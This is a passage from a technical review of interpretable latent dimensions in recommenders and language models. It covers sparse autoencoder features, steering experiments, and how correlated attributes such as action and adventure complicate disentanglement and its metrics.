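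They tested this on handwritten digits in random colours. The flow received the digit and the amounts of red and green, but not the amount of blue. In a two-dimensional plot of the original latent space, the digits formed clear clusters and the amount of blue showed no obvious pattern. In the plot of the new vectors, the digit clusters almost disappeared and the amount of blue changed gradually from one side to the other.

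A simple linear model could also recover blue without the labels, so the method did not add information about it. The method might still help a person notice blue without knowing to look for it, but Rogers and colleagues knew to look because they had withheld it themselves. Some information about the known factors also remained. With enough examples, a linear model could still predict the digit better than chance, partly because traits such as straight strokes are more common in some digits than in others.

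In photographs of galaxies, Rogers and colleagues removed the original class and regenerated each galaxy as a round one. The background and a yellow patch that came from the camera stayed the same. Comparing the two pictures shows which features the class label accounts for. Someone still has to recognise and name whatever is left, but they propose turning each discovery into a new label and repeating the process.

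Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the split into a language model, Steerling-8B. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* describes about 33,000 labelled concepts, about 100,000 that the model learns without labels, and a residual for whatever is left. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

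where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ to word $y$ and $\rho(y)$ is the contribution of the residual. Madsen and colleagues require an interpretable model to report $\rho(y)$ and to keep the attributed share above a stated threshold. An exact sum doesn't prevent leakage. They give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender: its contribution is correct to the last decimal, but its name is incomplete. A large share for "concepts" also needs a breakdown, because a concept that the model found for itself may have no name yet.

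### What a count would have to report

It is natural to ask what fraction of a model's dimensions people can interpret. The models above give very different fractions.

| Model | Dimensions | Labelled, or shown with a meaning | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacridVAE, as inspected | 10 per item | at most 4 | at most 40% |
| VAE for macaque recordings | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| Bird model with side channel | 522 | 22 | 4% |
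| Steerling-8B | about 133,000, plus a residual | about 33,000 | 25% |

These figures can't be compared, because in MacridVAE they count dimensions that someone chose to display, while in the others they count dimensions that received labels, whether or not those dimensions turned out clean. None of them estimates how often an unlabelled dimension in a small autoencoder has a meaning. Such an estimate would have to divide by the number of dimensions in use. A VAE often leaves some dimensions as pure noise, and including these would lower the fraction even though they contain nothing to interpret.

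How dimensions are chosen for inspection matters more than how many are inspected. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* shows 50 of the roughly 100,000 concepts that the model found without labels. A random sample of 50 would be enough to estimate how many of the concepts can be clearly named. If 45 of the 50 could be, the rate for the whole set would probably lie between 79 and 96 per cent. But if the 50 were chosen for their clarity, we could infer almost nothing about the rest.

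The last figure is the share of the output that the named dimensions explain. In Steerling-8B it follows from the sum, but a recommender's decoder mixes its dimensions, so researchers have to measure the share by fixing some dimensions at their average across users and ranking again. Suppose a list based only on popularity has an NDCG of 0.20 and the full model reaches 0.40. The model reaches 0.28 with the unnamed dimensions fixed and 0.38 with the named ones fixed. The named dimensions alone therefore provide 40 per cent of the improvement over the popularity list, and the unnamed ones alone provide 90 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because both groups carry some of the same tastes. A researcher who published only the first share would leave out that the model ranks almost as well without its named dimensions.

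## Sparse autoencoders: finding many dimensions first and naming them later

Nema and colleagues had to choose their attributes before training, so a taste that nobody thought of could only end up in an unlabelled dimension. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can name the dimensions last. They first train a recommender for accuracy alone, then train a second network to convert its dense user vectors into much longer ones in which most entries are zero. Finally, they use tags or genres to find out which entries mean something. Researchers also name MacridVAE's dimensions after training, but MacridVAE replaces the existing recommender, while a sparse autoencoder is added to it.

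Researchers usually call the entries of the longer vector "features". In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) looked for features in two recommenders that process a user's whole history at once, the VAE of Liang and colleagues and a simpler linear autoencoder called ELSA. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) looked for them in transformers, which use the order of a user's history to predict the next film or song. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) also used a transformer in *From Insight to Intervention*, but popularity was the only property they tried to find.

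### Rewriting a dense vector as a sparse one

Let $y$ be a user's dense vector. The type of sparse autoencoder that worked best for Spišák and colleagues computes the feature activations $a$ and the reconstruction $\hat y$ as

$$a = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(y-b_d)+b_e),\,k\big), \qquad \hat y = W_d\,a + b_d.$$

The network learns the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Suppose there are six features, $k$ is 2, and the encoder's scores are 0.9, −0.3, 2.1, 0.4, −1.0 and 1.3. TopK keeps only 2.1 and 1.3. Each column of $W_d$ is a feature's direction in the dense space, so the decoder rebuilds the user's dense vector as 2.1 times the third feature's direction plus 1.3 times the sixth's, plus $b_d$.

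Training leaves the recommender as it is and minimises

$$\sum_u \|y_u-\hat y_u\|^2 + \lambda\,\|a_u\|_1,$$

where $\|a_u\|_1$ is the sum of user $u$'s activations. With TopK, the second term mainly prevents very large activations. Klenitskiy and colleagues do without TopK and rely on $\lambda$ alone to push activations to zero.

Sparsity makes training favor some directions over others. Suppose a user likes horror with strength 1 and has no taste for comedy. With one feature for each taste, the activations are 1 and 0. If the two features are rotated by 45 degrees, both activations have a size of 0.71. Both versions can rebuild the vector equally well, but the rotated one uses two features instead of one, and its activations add up to 1.41 instead of 1. Sparsity only helps if most users have few of the tastes at once, and even then it doesn't guarantee that the features will match the tastes.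 Mueller and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders trained on pairs have an identifiability proof that ordinary ones lack. Klenitskiy and colleagues averaged five training runs per setting because the match between features and genres varied from run to run.

The rewriting loses some information, so the recommender gets slightly worse even before anyone adjusts anything. The sparse layers in the table had between 2,048 and 8,192 features.

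| Study and data | Numbers in the dense vector | Active features per vector | NDCG kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spišák and colleagues, ELSA, films | 1,024 | 8 | 87% |
| Same | 1,024 | 32 | 94% |
| Klenitskiy and colleagues, films | 64 | 9 on average | 87% |
| Same | 64 | 29 on average | 95% |
| Same | 64 | 102 on average | 98% |
| Ahmadov and Mansoury, films | 64 | 36 to 56 | 99.8% |
| Ahmadov and Mansoury, restaurants | 64 | 36 to 56 | 97.5% |

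The best figures are less impressive than they look, because Klenitskiy and colleagues used 102 active features in their main experiments. Their "sparse" code for a user therefore has more non-zero entries than the 64 numbers it replaces, and is sparse only relative to the 2,048 features available. ELSA's vectors are a harder test, in which 32 active features replaced 1,024 numbers. Changing the loss to compare only the angle between $y$ and $\hat y$ raised the share of NDCG kept from 94 to 97 per cent. The VAE's vectors were difficult to rebuild without losing accuracy, and the angle-based loss made the problem much worse.

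### Matching features to attributes

Spišák and colleagues named the features using tags that people had attached to films. They fed each film through the network as if it were a user's entire history and recorded which features it activated. They then multiplied these activations by a table of how often people gave each tag to each film, which produced a score for every pair of tag and feature.

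A high score can mean two things, so they weighted the scores in two ways. One weighting finds the feature most *unique* to a tag, meaning the one that gets an unusually large share of its activity from that tag. The other finds the feature most *representative* of the tag, meaning one that accounts for much of the tag's activity without also responding to every other tag. For "love story", the most unique feature might be one that responds only to *Titanic*, and the most representative might be a broader one for romantic films.

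In the ELSA version, 834 of the 8,192 features, or about 10 per cent, were the most unique match for at least one tag. That is far more names than the 20 clusters of Nema and colleagues could have supplied. But the rule gives every tag a best match, however poor, so the count is little evidence that the matches are good. Spišák and colleagues also measured how far each tag's pattern of activity departed from the average pattern. People's names departed the most, and "quentin tarantino" was among the most distinctive tags in every version they tested. The least distinctive were "boring" and "bd-r", a type of optical disc.

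Klenitskiy and colleagues used a simpler rule. For each of 19 film genres, they chose the feature whose activation correlated most strongly with that genre.

| Genre | Share of the data | Correlation with best feature | Share of the genre's occurrences that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 7% | 0.71 | 89% |
| Science fiction | 18% | 0.64 | 87% |
| Western | 2% | 0.44 | 58% |
| Thriller | 28% | 0.38 | 53% |
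| Drama | 47% | 0.32 | 37% |
| Crime | 20% | 0.29 | 34% |

The average over all genres was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the transformer's own 64 dimensions. Picking the best match from 2,048 candidates instead of 64 should give some advantage, but the average stopped rising once the layer had more than about 256 features, so the number of candidates probably isn't the main reason for the gap. A linear classifier trained on the genre labels reached 0.7, so anyone who only wants to read a known genre from the vector is better off training on labels.

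Animation and children's films had the same best feature, as did thrillers and mysteries. The 19 genres therefore account for at most 17 features, less than 1 per cent of the layer. Klenitskiy and colleagues also tried the 20 most frequent of each of actors, directors, production companies and countries. Even if each of these had its own feature, the total would be 97, under 5 per cent of the layer. Directors and actors matched better than genres, with average correlations of 0.52 and 0.51, while countries averaged 0.22.

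Ahmadov and Mansoury needed no tags, because anyone can count how often people choose an item. They invented 409,600 users who had chosen only from the most popular tenth of items and as many who had chosen only from the least popular tenth. For each feature $j$ they compared the activations in the two groups by

$$d_j = \frac{\mu_{j,\mathrm{pop}}-\mu_{j,\mathrm{unpop}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{j,\mathrm{pop}}^2+\sigma_{j,\mathrm{unpop}}^2)/2}},$$

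where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. If a feature averages 1.2 for one group and 0.4 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both, $d_j$ is 2. A feature counts as matched when $d_j$ is further from zero than a threshold that the researchers set between 0 and 2. They give no count of the features that passed.

Invented users this extreme might activate features that have little to do with popularity among real people. To check, Ahmadov and Mansoury took the feature with the highest $d_j$ and found the ten real users who activated it most. On all three data sets, these users had chosen a larger share of popular items than the median user. For the feature with the lowest $d_j$, the top ten users' share was below the median.

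### Dead, duplicated, split and missing features

Some features never become active. TopK passes no training signal to a feature outside the top $k$, so one that drops out early may never return. Ahmadov and Mansoury add a loss that revives such "dead" features by training them to rebuild whatever the active ones missed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} = \|(y-\hat y)-\hat e\|^2,$$

where $\hat e$ is the dead features' attempt at the missing part. Spišák and colleagues left this out because their layers were not very wide. None of the recommender studies reports how many features were dead at the end, which matters for any count of names. If half of the 8,192 features were dead, the 834 matched ones would be 20 per cent of the rest.

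One feature can also be the best match for several tags. This is harmless for "superhero", "super-hero" and "comic book", which shared a feature. Another feature was the best match for "ralph fiennes", "anthony hopkins", "edward norton", "fbi" and "hannibal lecter". Spišák and colleagues conclude that it represents films about the cannibal killer Hannibal Lecter, in which all these actors appear. If a panel offered this feature as the control for Ralph Fiennes, a fan of his costume dramas who turned it up would presumably get more Hannibal Lecter films.

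Popular films cause similar mergers. "Space action", "space adventure" and "classic sci-fi" shared a feature, probably because the first *Star Wars* film has all three tags and accounts for over 0.6 per cent of tag uses in the data.

Conversely, one attribute can be split over several features. Klenitskiy and colleagues found one feature for the *Star Wars* series and others that responded to single episodes. Across the 100 examples that activated each feature most, one episode feature had 97 per cent of its activity on "Episode I", and another had 98 per cent on "Episode IV". Someone who turned down only the series feature might therefore keep getting "Episode IV". Mueller and colleagues measured splitting on their artificial sentences by training classifiers on a limited number of features. The classifiers generally stopped improving at about ten features, although the sentences varied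 in only four concepts.

Other attributes have no good feature. Pop makes up 45 per cent of the song data, but its best feature had a correlation of only 0.23, and one of the transformer's own dimensions had a much stronger one. Klenitskiy and colleagues think pop is so broad that each feature captures only part of it. In BERT4Rec, one of their two transformers, the best feature for Westerns had a correlation of 0.16. Turning it up made the model recommend many more war films but hardly changed the number of Westerns. The other transformer, GPTRec, had a feature for Westerns, and turning it up increased only Westerns. Both transformers learned from the same film data, so a missing feature doesn't mean that the data contain no sign of the taste.

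Sparse autoencoders raise the number of named dimensions from a handful to hundreds, but they also raise the number of unnamed ones to thousands, so they don't close the gap between the two. Some of the unnamed dimensions are easy to interpret once somebody examines them. Klenitskiy and colleagues found features for Japanese animation, films not in English and films from the 1980s, none of which is a genre in their data. They describe a substantial proportion of the features they examined as meaningful, but give no figure.

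The long vector does make a better count possible. In the ELSA model whose features Spišák and colleagues tried to name, each user has at most 16 active features, so a researcher could count how many of them have names and measure how much of the ranking depends on the named ones. None of the recommender studies did this. The count would also have to include the part of the dense vector that the features do not reconstruct. Mueller and colleagues add that part back when they adjust a language model, which preserves the output but leaves some information that no feature represents.

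### Adjusting the features of a recommender

To steer towards a tag, Spišák and colleagues rescale the user's activations so that they sum to 1 and then mix in the chosen feature $j$:

$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,\bar a + \alpha\, \mathbf{1}_j,$$

where $\bar a$ is the rescaled vector, $\mathbf{1}_j$ is 1 for feature $j$ and 0 for the others, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose a user has 0.75 on a feature for film noir and 0.25 on one for musicals. With $\alpha$ at 0.15, asking for love stories gives 0.64, 0.21 and 0.15. This works even if the user has never watched a love story. Multiplying the feature, as Nema and colleagues did with their dimensions, would leave it at zero.

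In one example, a fan of classic Hollywood films and musicals asked for love stories and got *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*. To test the method more widely, Spišák and colleagues steered each user's recommendations towards the tag that was most overrepresented in the user's held-out films, compared with the history the model had seen. This imitates a person who knows what they want next, but it also inflates the accuracy figures, because the same held-out films determine both the steering and the score.

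With ELSA and $\alpha$ at 0.1, the lists contained more films with the requested tag and stayed relevant. The most representative feature gave a better trade-off than the most unique one, which could promote only a fraction of the tag's films. In the VAE, steering by the most representative feature failed completely, because many tags shared the same one. Yet the VAE's features had looked the most selective when Spišák and colleagues measured how narrowly activity was concentrated, so someone relying on that measure alone would have expected the VAE to be the better model to steer.

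Klenitskiy and colleagues replaced the activation of one feature with a fixed value between −10 and 10, and counted the genres in each user's top ten. For action, children's films, fantasy, science fiction and Westerns, the genre's share of GPTRec's lists rose steadily from almost nothing to a very high level as the value increased. One user's list was mostly action films and thrillers. Setting the science fiction feature to 2 added several science fiction films, and setting it to 5 produced a list of only science fiction films, although many of the new films were also action films or thrillers.

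Activation values between −2 and 2 usually reduced NDCG by less than 10 per cent. Values above 5 could cause large losses, and strongly negative values did similar damage. ReLU never produces a negative activation, so the decoder was never trained on values below zero. Changing one genre also changed related ones. For example, increasing fantasy also increased adventure. This is a side effect only if the user thinks of the genres as separate.

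The linear classifier is a fairer baseline for this control than the transformer's own dimensions. Klenitskiy and colleagues moved the user vector along the direction that the classifier had learned from genre labels, and compared the results with those from the sparse features. The two methods did about equally well for science fiction, action and fantasy. The classifier did better for children's films, and the sparse feature did better for Westerns. So the labels helped much more with identifying genres than with controlling them.

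Ahmadov and Mansoury moved many features at once. They lowered each feature linked to popular items by

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{pop}}\,\frac{|d_j|}{\max_i |d_i|}\,\sigma_j$$

and raised those linked to unpopular items by a similar amount, with a strength of its own. With a strength of 3, a feature whose $d_j$ is half the maximum moves by one and a half standard deviations. They measured the share of the catalogue that appeared in at least five users' lists, and compared their method with two controls. One applied the same changes to randomly chosen features, and the other added random noise to the right features. The figures are for a threshold of 1, with settings meant to keep the loss of NDCG within 10 per cent.

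| Data | Matched features | Random features | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 56.5% | 47.9% | 47.4% |
| Beers | 29.4% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
| Restaurants | 35.9% | 34.0% | 33.7% |

Choosing the right features clearly matters for films and beers. For restaurants, the advantage over random features is small, and at a threshold of 1.5 the random features did slightly better. Ahmadov and Mansoury overstate their results when they conclude that the method improves fairness without sacrificing accuracy. In their own tests, NDCG fell at high strengths, and it fell sooner when they suppressed the popular features than when they boosted the unpopular ones.

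### What language models add

Researchers have compared sparse autoencoders with supervised methods on far more concepts in language models than in recommenders. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts from automatically written descriptions of sparse features in two Gemma models. For each concept, they generated 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept.

They tested whether each method could detect the concept in new texts and make the model write about it. Another language model gave the writing separate grades from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a text graded 0 on any of them scores zero.

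| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average vectors with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse feature chosen with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

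Using the 144 labels to choose the feature made detection much better but did not improve steering. The linear classifier was one of the best detectors but the worst method in the table for steering, so a method that identifies a concept well may not control it well. Wu and colleagues add that the automatic descriptions tend to be shallow and about single words, so the low scores partly reflect poor names.

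In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) named features with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They treated each feature as a detector that predicts a tag when the feature is active on a large enough share of the words in a post. They scored every pair of feature and tag, with a heavy penalty for false alarms. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs.

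On several forums these features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though overall still less well than prompting. The comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA score comes from the original 500 concepts. Prompting also improved with the new tags, which suggests that they were easier. Wu and colleagues started from a concept and tested whether a method could produce it, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best pairs and so started from features that matched a tag well. Jørgensen and Hansen's result is good evidence that human tags can be used to find features that do what their names suggest, but it doesn't show that a requested concept will have such a feature.

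Dropping the check of how each feature affects the output made only a modest difference. This is surprising because Arad and colleagues had found that features that detect a concept often fail to produce it. A well-named feature may give more control than Arad and colleagues' examples suggest, at least for broad topics like those of a forum. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless call steering "controlled damage" and consider it mainly useful for checking whether a feature's name is right.

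All these methods use labels only after the sparse autoencoder is trained. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which instead uses labels to learn one direction per concept, training it both to detect the concept and to produce it. They built directions for 16,000 concepts, and adding another doesn't require retraining the rest. Unlike with a sparse autoencoder, however, somebody has to think of each concept first. Steerling-8B combines labelled and unlabelled concepts.

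*AxBench* grades one concept at a time, so a method could score well while changing many other things. Mueller and colleagues measured these side effects by dividing a feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on the values of all the others. When the concepts were almost uncorrelated in training, the average score in the larger of their two models was 0.25 for a ReLU autoencoder, 0.45 for TopK and 0.37 for the kind trained on pairs. The sum covers seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "negative sentiment", so a score of 0.25 means that the average effect on each is about half the effect on the target.

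Adjusting two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects don't come from features interfering with each other.

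## Attributes that occur together

Some side effects come from the data. Many action films are also adventure films, and people who watch a lot of one usually watch a lot of the other. "Sad" and "melancholy" overlap so much that Nema and colleagues put them in a single cluster. Yet most methods for separating latent dimensions push them towards independence. This idea is older than the VAE. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, stated that the factors behind real data tend to change independently of one another. The factors do vary independently in the images usually used to test these methods, but people's tastes are often correlated.

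### Two attributes with a correlation of 0.8

Suppose a film site knows exactly how much each user likes action, $y_1$, and adventure, $y_2$. Both scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation across users is 0.8. A designer wants two uncorrelated latent dimensions, one for each score, each with variance 1.

If the first dimension simply equals the action score, the second can hold only the part of the adventure score that action doesn't predict:

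$$z_1 = y_1, \qquad z_2 = \frac{y_2 - 0.8\,y_1}{0.6}.$$

Suppose action and adventure scores each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 times the action score from the adventure score leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with action. Dividing this remainder by 0.6, the square root of $1-0.8^2$, brings its variance back to 1 and gives $z_2$. The correlation of $z_2$ with adventure is $(1-0.8^2)/0.6 = 0.6$, the highest possible for a dimension uncorrelated with action. "Adventure" is still a poor name for $z_2$, because someone who scores 2 on both genres gets 0.67, while someone who scores 0 on adventure and −2 on action gets 2.67.

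The designer can also share the loss evenly:

$$z_1 = 1.49\,y_1 - 0.75\,y_2, \qquad z_2 = 1.49\,y_2 - 0.75\,y_1.$$

Each dimension now has a correlation of 0.89 with its own attribute, but also one of 0.45 with the other attribute.

### The trade-off for any number of attributes

Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, start from a finished latent vector $Z$ and labels $Y$ for one attribute per dimension. They multiply $Z$ by a matrix $T$, chosen so that each new dimension correlates as strongly as possible with its own attribute under one of four regimes.

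*Unconstrained* dimensions have no other condition to meet, so each one is the best linear prediction of its attribute from the whole latent vector. *Independent* dimensions must be uncorrelated with each other. *Intermediate* dimensions lie between these two, and a number $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 sets how far along they are. *Exclusive* dimensions may correlate with each other, but each must have zero correlation with every attribute except its own. All four have exact solutions:

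$$T_{\mathrm{ex}} = D\,\Sigma_{ZY}^{-1}, \qquad T_0 = M^{-1}\Sigma_{ZY}^{\top}\Sigma_Z^{-1},$$

$$T_\lambda = D\big((1-\lambda)M^{-1}+\lambda I\big)\Sigma_{ZY}^{\top}\Sigma_Z^{-1}, \qquad T_1 = D\,\Sigma_{ZY}^{\top}\Sigma_Z^{-1}.$$

$\Sigma_Z$ is the covariance matrix of the old dimensions, $\Sigma_{ZY}$ contains their covariances with the attributes, and $M = (\Sigma_{ZY}^{\top}\Sigma_Z^{-1}\Sigma_{ZY})^{1/2}$. In each regime, $D$ rescales the new dimensions to variance 1.

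Łazęcka and Szczurek proved that the total correlation between dimensions and their own attributes is lowest for exclusive dimensions, higher for independent ones, and highest for unconstrained ones. Between these regimes, it rises with $\lambda$. The regimes tie only if $M$ is diagonal, which in the film example would mean that action and adventure were uncorrelated.

The table applies the formulas to the two genres. Its last two columns come from converting the dimensions back into attribute scores. They show how much each taste changes when someone raises the action dimension by 1 and leaves the adventure dimension alone.

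| Regime | Correlation with own attribute | With the other attribute | Between the dimensions | Change in action | Change in adventure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 0.60 | 0 | −0.80 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Independent | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Intermediate, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Unconstrained | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |

Exclusive dimensions, which each correlate only with their own attribute, have the worst side effects here when used as sliders. The exclusive adventure dimension is $(y_2-0.8y_1)/0.6$, so raising action while keeping this dimension constant also raises adventure by 0.8 times as much. The unconstrained dimensions give the cleanest control because each one is the attribute itself, even though they correlate strongly across users.

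The experiments test the trade-off between matching and independence, but not what happens when someone changes the value of a dimension and decodes the result. Łazęcka and Szczurek first transformed the vectors of three already trained image models, using 2,000 pictures with labels for 20 kinds of animal. The new dimensions matched the animals far better than the best single dimensions of the original vectors, and the regimes appeared in the predicted order.

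They also built the transformations into a factor analysis, a linear model that explains many measurements by a few factors. Some factors are each matched to an attribute and the rest have none, much like the supervised and remaining dimensions of a VAE. The model first learns the factors, then applies $T$ and readjusts its other parameters, so trying another $\lambda$ takes little computation. The data covered gene activity, microRNA and proteins from 150 breast cancer patients, with three tumour subtypes as the attributes. As $\lambda$ rose, the factors matched the subtypes better and became less independent. Each factor also explained more of the molecular data at the highest $\lambda$, where the factors were unconstrained, than at the lowest, where they were independent.

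Subtypes are unusual among correlated attributes because each patient has exactly one, so they correlate negatively by definition. Action and adventure, by contrast, often apply to the same film. The evidence for positively correlated attributes comes from simulations, which showed the same trade-off.

### Why training without labels mixes correlated factors

Łazęcka and Szczurek chose their regimes deliberately. An ordinary VAE has a prior with independent dimensions, which favours mixing the true factors whenever they correlate. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that a model with such a prior can match the distribution of data with correlated factors exactly only if its dimensions mix those factors.

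They give the example of foot length and body height. A model with a separate, independent dimension for each would often generate tall people with tiny feet, who are rare in the data. This lowers the model's average log-likelihood by the KL divergence between the true distribution of the factors and the one the model implies. For two normal factors with a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is at least $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.8^2) = 0.51$ nats per example. The evenly mixed pair from the film example avoids this reduction. Mixed solutions are as good as separated ones when the factors are independent, by the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, and better when the factors are correlated.

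Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 models with six unsupervised methods on pictures in which they had made one pair of factors correlate. They then scored how strongly two factors shared latent dimensions, with a higher score meaning more sharing. To compute the score, they linked each factor to the dimensions that help predict it, removed links below a rising cut-off, and recorded the cut-off at which the two factors were no longer connected.

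| Correlated pair | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

On Shapes3D, one dimension typically varied with both size and angle, and another captured small departures from that pattern. The effect was much smaller on the other two data sets, partly because the models already mixed those factors more when they were uncorrelated.

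The standard separation scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew, because they average over all the factors and only one pair had changed. Träuble and colleagues detected the poor separation by computing DCI disentanglement for the correlated pair alone. When two attributes may overlap, it therefore helps to check that pair separately.

### What labels and pairs repaired

A few labels can undo some of the mixing after training. Träuble and colleagues used labels to find the two dimensions most involved, fitted a linear regression to predict the two factors from those dimensions, and replaced the dimensions with the predictions. On Shapes3D with strong correlation, 100 labelled pictures lowered the mixing score from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels it was still 0.15, about twice the score of other pairs. With medium correlation, 100 labels lowered it from 0.26 to 0.10, close to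 normal.

The regression fails if the mixing involves further dimensions, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order. A small neural network did better on colour, lowering the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16 with 1,000 labels. But those labels came from a sample in which the two factors were independent. To get such labels, a film site would have to find people who like action but dislike adventure, and its data lack these people.

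Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models with the adaptive pair method on pairs of pictures that differed in one factor. They kept the correlation between size and angle intact, so when only size changed, it could change only a little. However strong the correlation, the models separated the factors much better than unsupervised models did, often with a perfect DCI score. Even a small change in size alone is informative, because a representation that mixed size and angle would change in two dimensions. To use this method, a recommender would need something like two viewing histories that differ only in the taste for action.

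### Conditions weaker than independence

Labels don't solve the problem if training also forces the dimensions to be independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two attributes that again have a correlation of 0.8, observed with some noise. (The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but its results fit 0.1.) It compares three linear models, all with full labels, and measures how much of the attributes' variance each explains.

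| Training objective | Attributes still correlated | Attributes no longer correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the labels | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Predict the labels, with independent dimensions | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Predict the labels, with conditionally independent dimensions | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The first model uses each attribute as evidence about the other, which helps with noisy data, but only while the attributes stay correlated. A recommender trained on user labels would presumably do the same, treating some adventure viewing as evidence that a user likes action. Requiring the dimensions to be independent makes the problem worse because the attributes themselves are correlated.

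Conditional independence allows only the correlation between latent dimensions that the attributes explain. Among users who like action equally, the action dimension should not help predict the adventure dimension, and the same should hold among users who like adventure equally. To train for this, Funke and colleagues take examples with the same label, swap parts of their latent vectors, and train a second network to tell swapped vectors from real ones. The encoder learns to produce vectors that the second network cannot tell from swapped ones.

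A test of the conditional method used celebrity photographs chosen so that most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. A model trained only to predict the labels failed on 49 per cent of the rare unsmiling men, and the conditional method failed on 25 per cent. The conditional method also did better than the other methods when there were fewer labels. But it works only for attributes with separate categories, and someone has to decide in advance which correlations the model should not rely on.

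Without labels, a method can require only that every combination of values be possible, as Simon and colleagues do in their proof for dependent factors. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* turns this requirement into a penalty. For each pair of dimensions, the method combines every value of one in a batch of examples with every value of the other, then finds the combination furthest from its nearest real example. If the batch contains (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the missing combination is (1, 0), at a distance of 1. Training reduces this distance.

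Two factors pass this test if their values fill a square, even unevenly. Rotating them leaves the corners empty, so the rotated factors fail. The mixtures in the impossibility theorem also pass, so the method still depends on the networks' inductive biases. The table shows the method's effect on the median DCI disentanglement of a β-VAE, tested on images whose factors are uncorrelated.

| Correlation during training | Shapes3D, β-VAE | Shapes3D, with penalty | dSprites, β-VAE | dSprites, with penalty |
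|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.707 | 0.912 | 0.322 | 0.499 |
| One pair of factors | 0.716 | 0.809 | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Two pairs | 0.556 | 0.676 | 0.075 | 0.173 |
| One factor with all the others | 0.380 | 0.635 | 0.114 | 0.158 |

The penalty improves results in every row, but by about as much without correlation as with it, so tolerance of correlated factors can't fully explain the improvement. Correlation still makes results much worse, especially on dSprites.

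*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) gives several conditions based on how factors act on the data, which hold regardless of how often the factors' values occur together. They guarantee that groups of dimensions are separated from each other, but action and adventure might remain in the same group.

### Scores that disagree about overlapping attributes

Metrics of separation can also disagree when attributes are correlated. Łazęcka and Szczurek found that DCI disentanglement rose as they relaxed the requirement that dimensions be independent, while the SAP score, the gap in how well the two best dimensions predict an attribute, was higher for independent dimensions. In the film example, the unconstrained dimensions have a DCI disentanglement of 1 and the independent ones 0.08. The unconstrained dimensions have a lower SAP score, 0.36 compared with 0.60, because a perfect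 action dimension also predicts adventure quite well.

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, argue that the definition needs to change. If most yellow fruit in the data are bananas, even a perfect shape dimension carries information about colour. They ask instead whether the dimension says anything more about colour once the shape is known. For dimension $Z_j$, factor $Y_i$ and input $X$, they propose two scores:

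$$\text{minimality} = \frac{I(Z_j;Y_i)}{I(Z_j;X)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{I(Y_i;Z_j)}{I(Y_i;X)}.$$

Minimality is the share of a latent dimension's information that is about its factor, and sufficiency is the share of the factor's information that the dimension contains. In tests on 36 encoders for each of three image data sets, when the factors became dependent on each other, sufficiency still reliably indicated how well a single dimension predicted a factor, but the older scores became much less reliable.

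By design, a dimension that mixes two factors gets a higher minimality score the more strongly the factors correlate. A dimension that mixes action and adventure could therefore score fairly high, even though adjusting it would change both.

### Matching words or moving separately

A designer has to choose between dimensions that match people's words but are correlated across users, and dimensions that vary separately but match the words less well.

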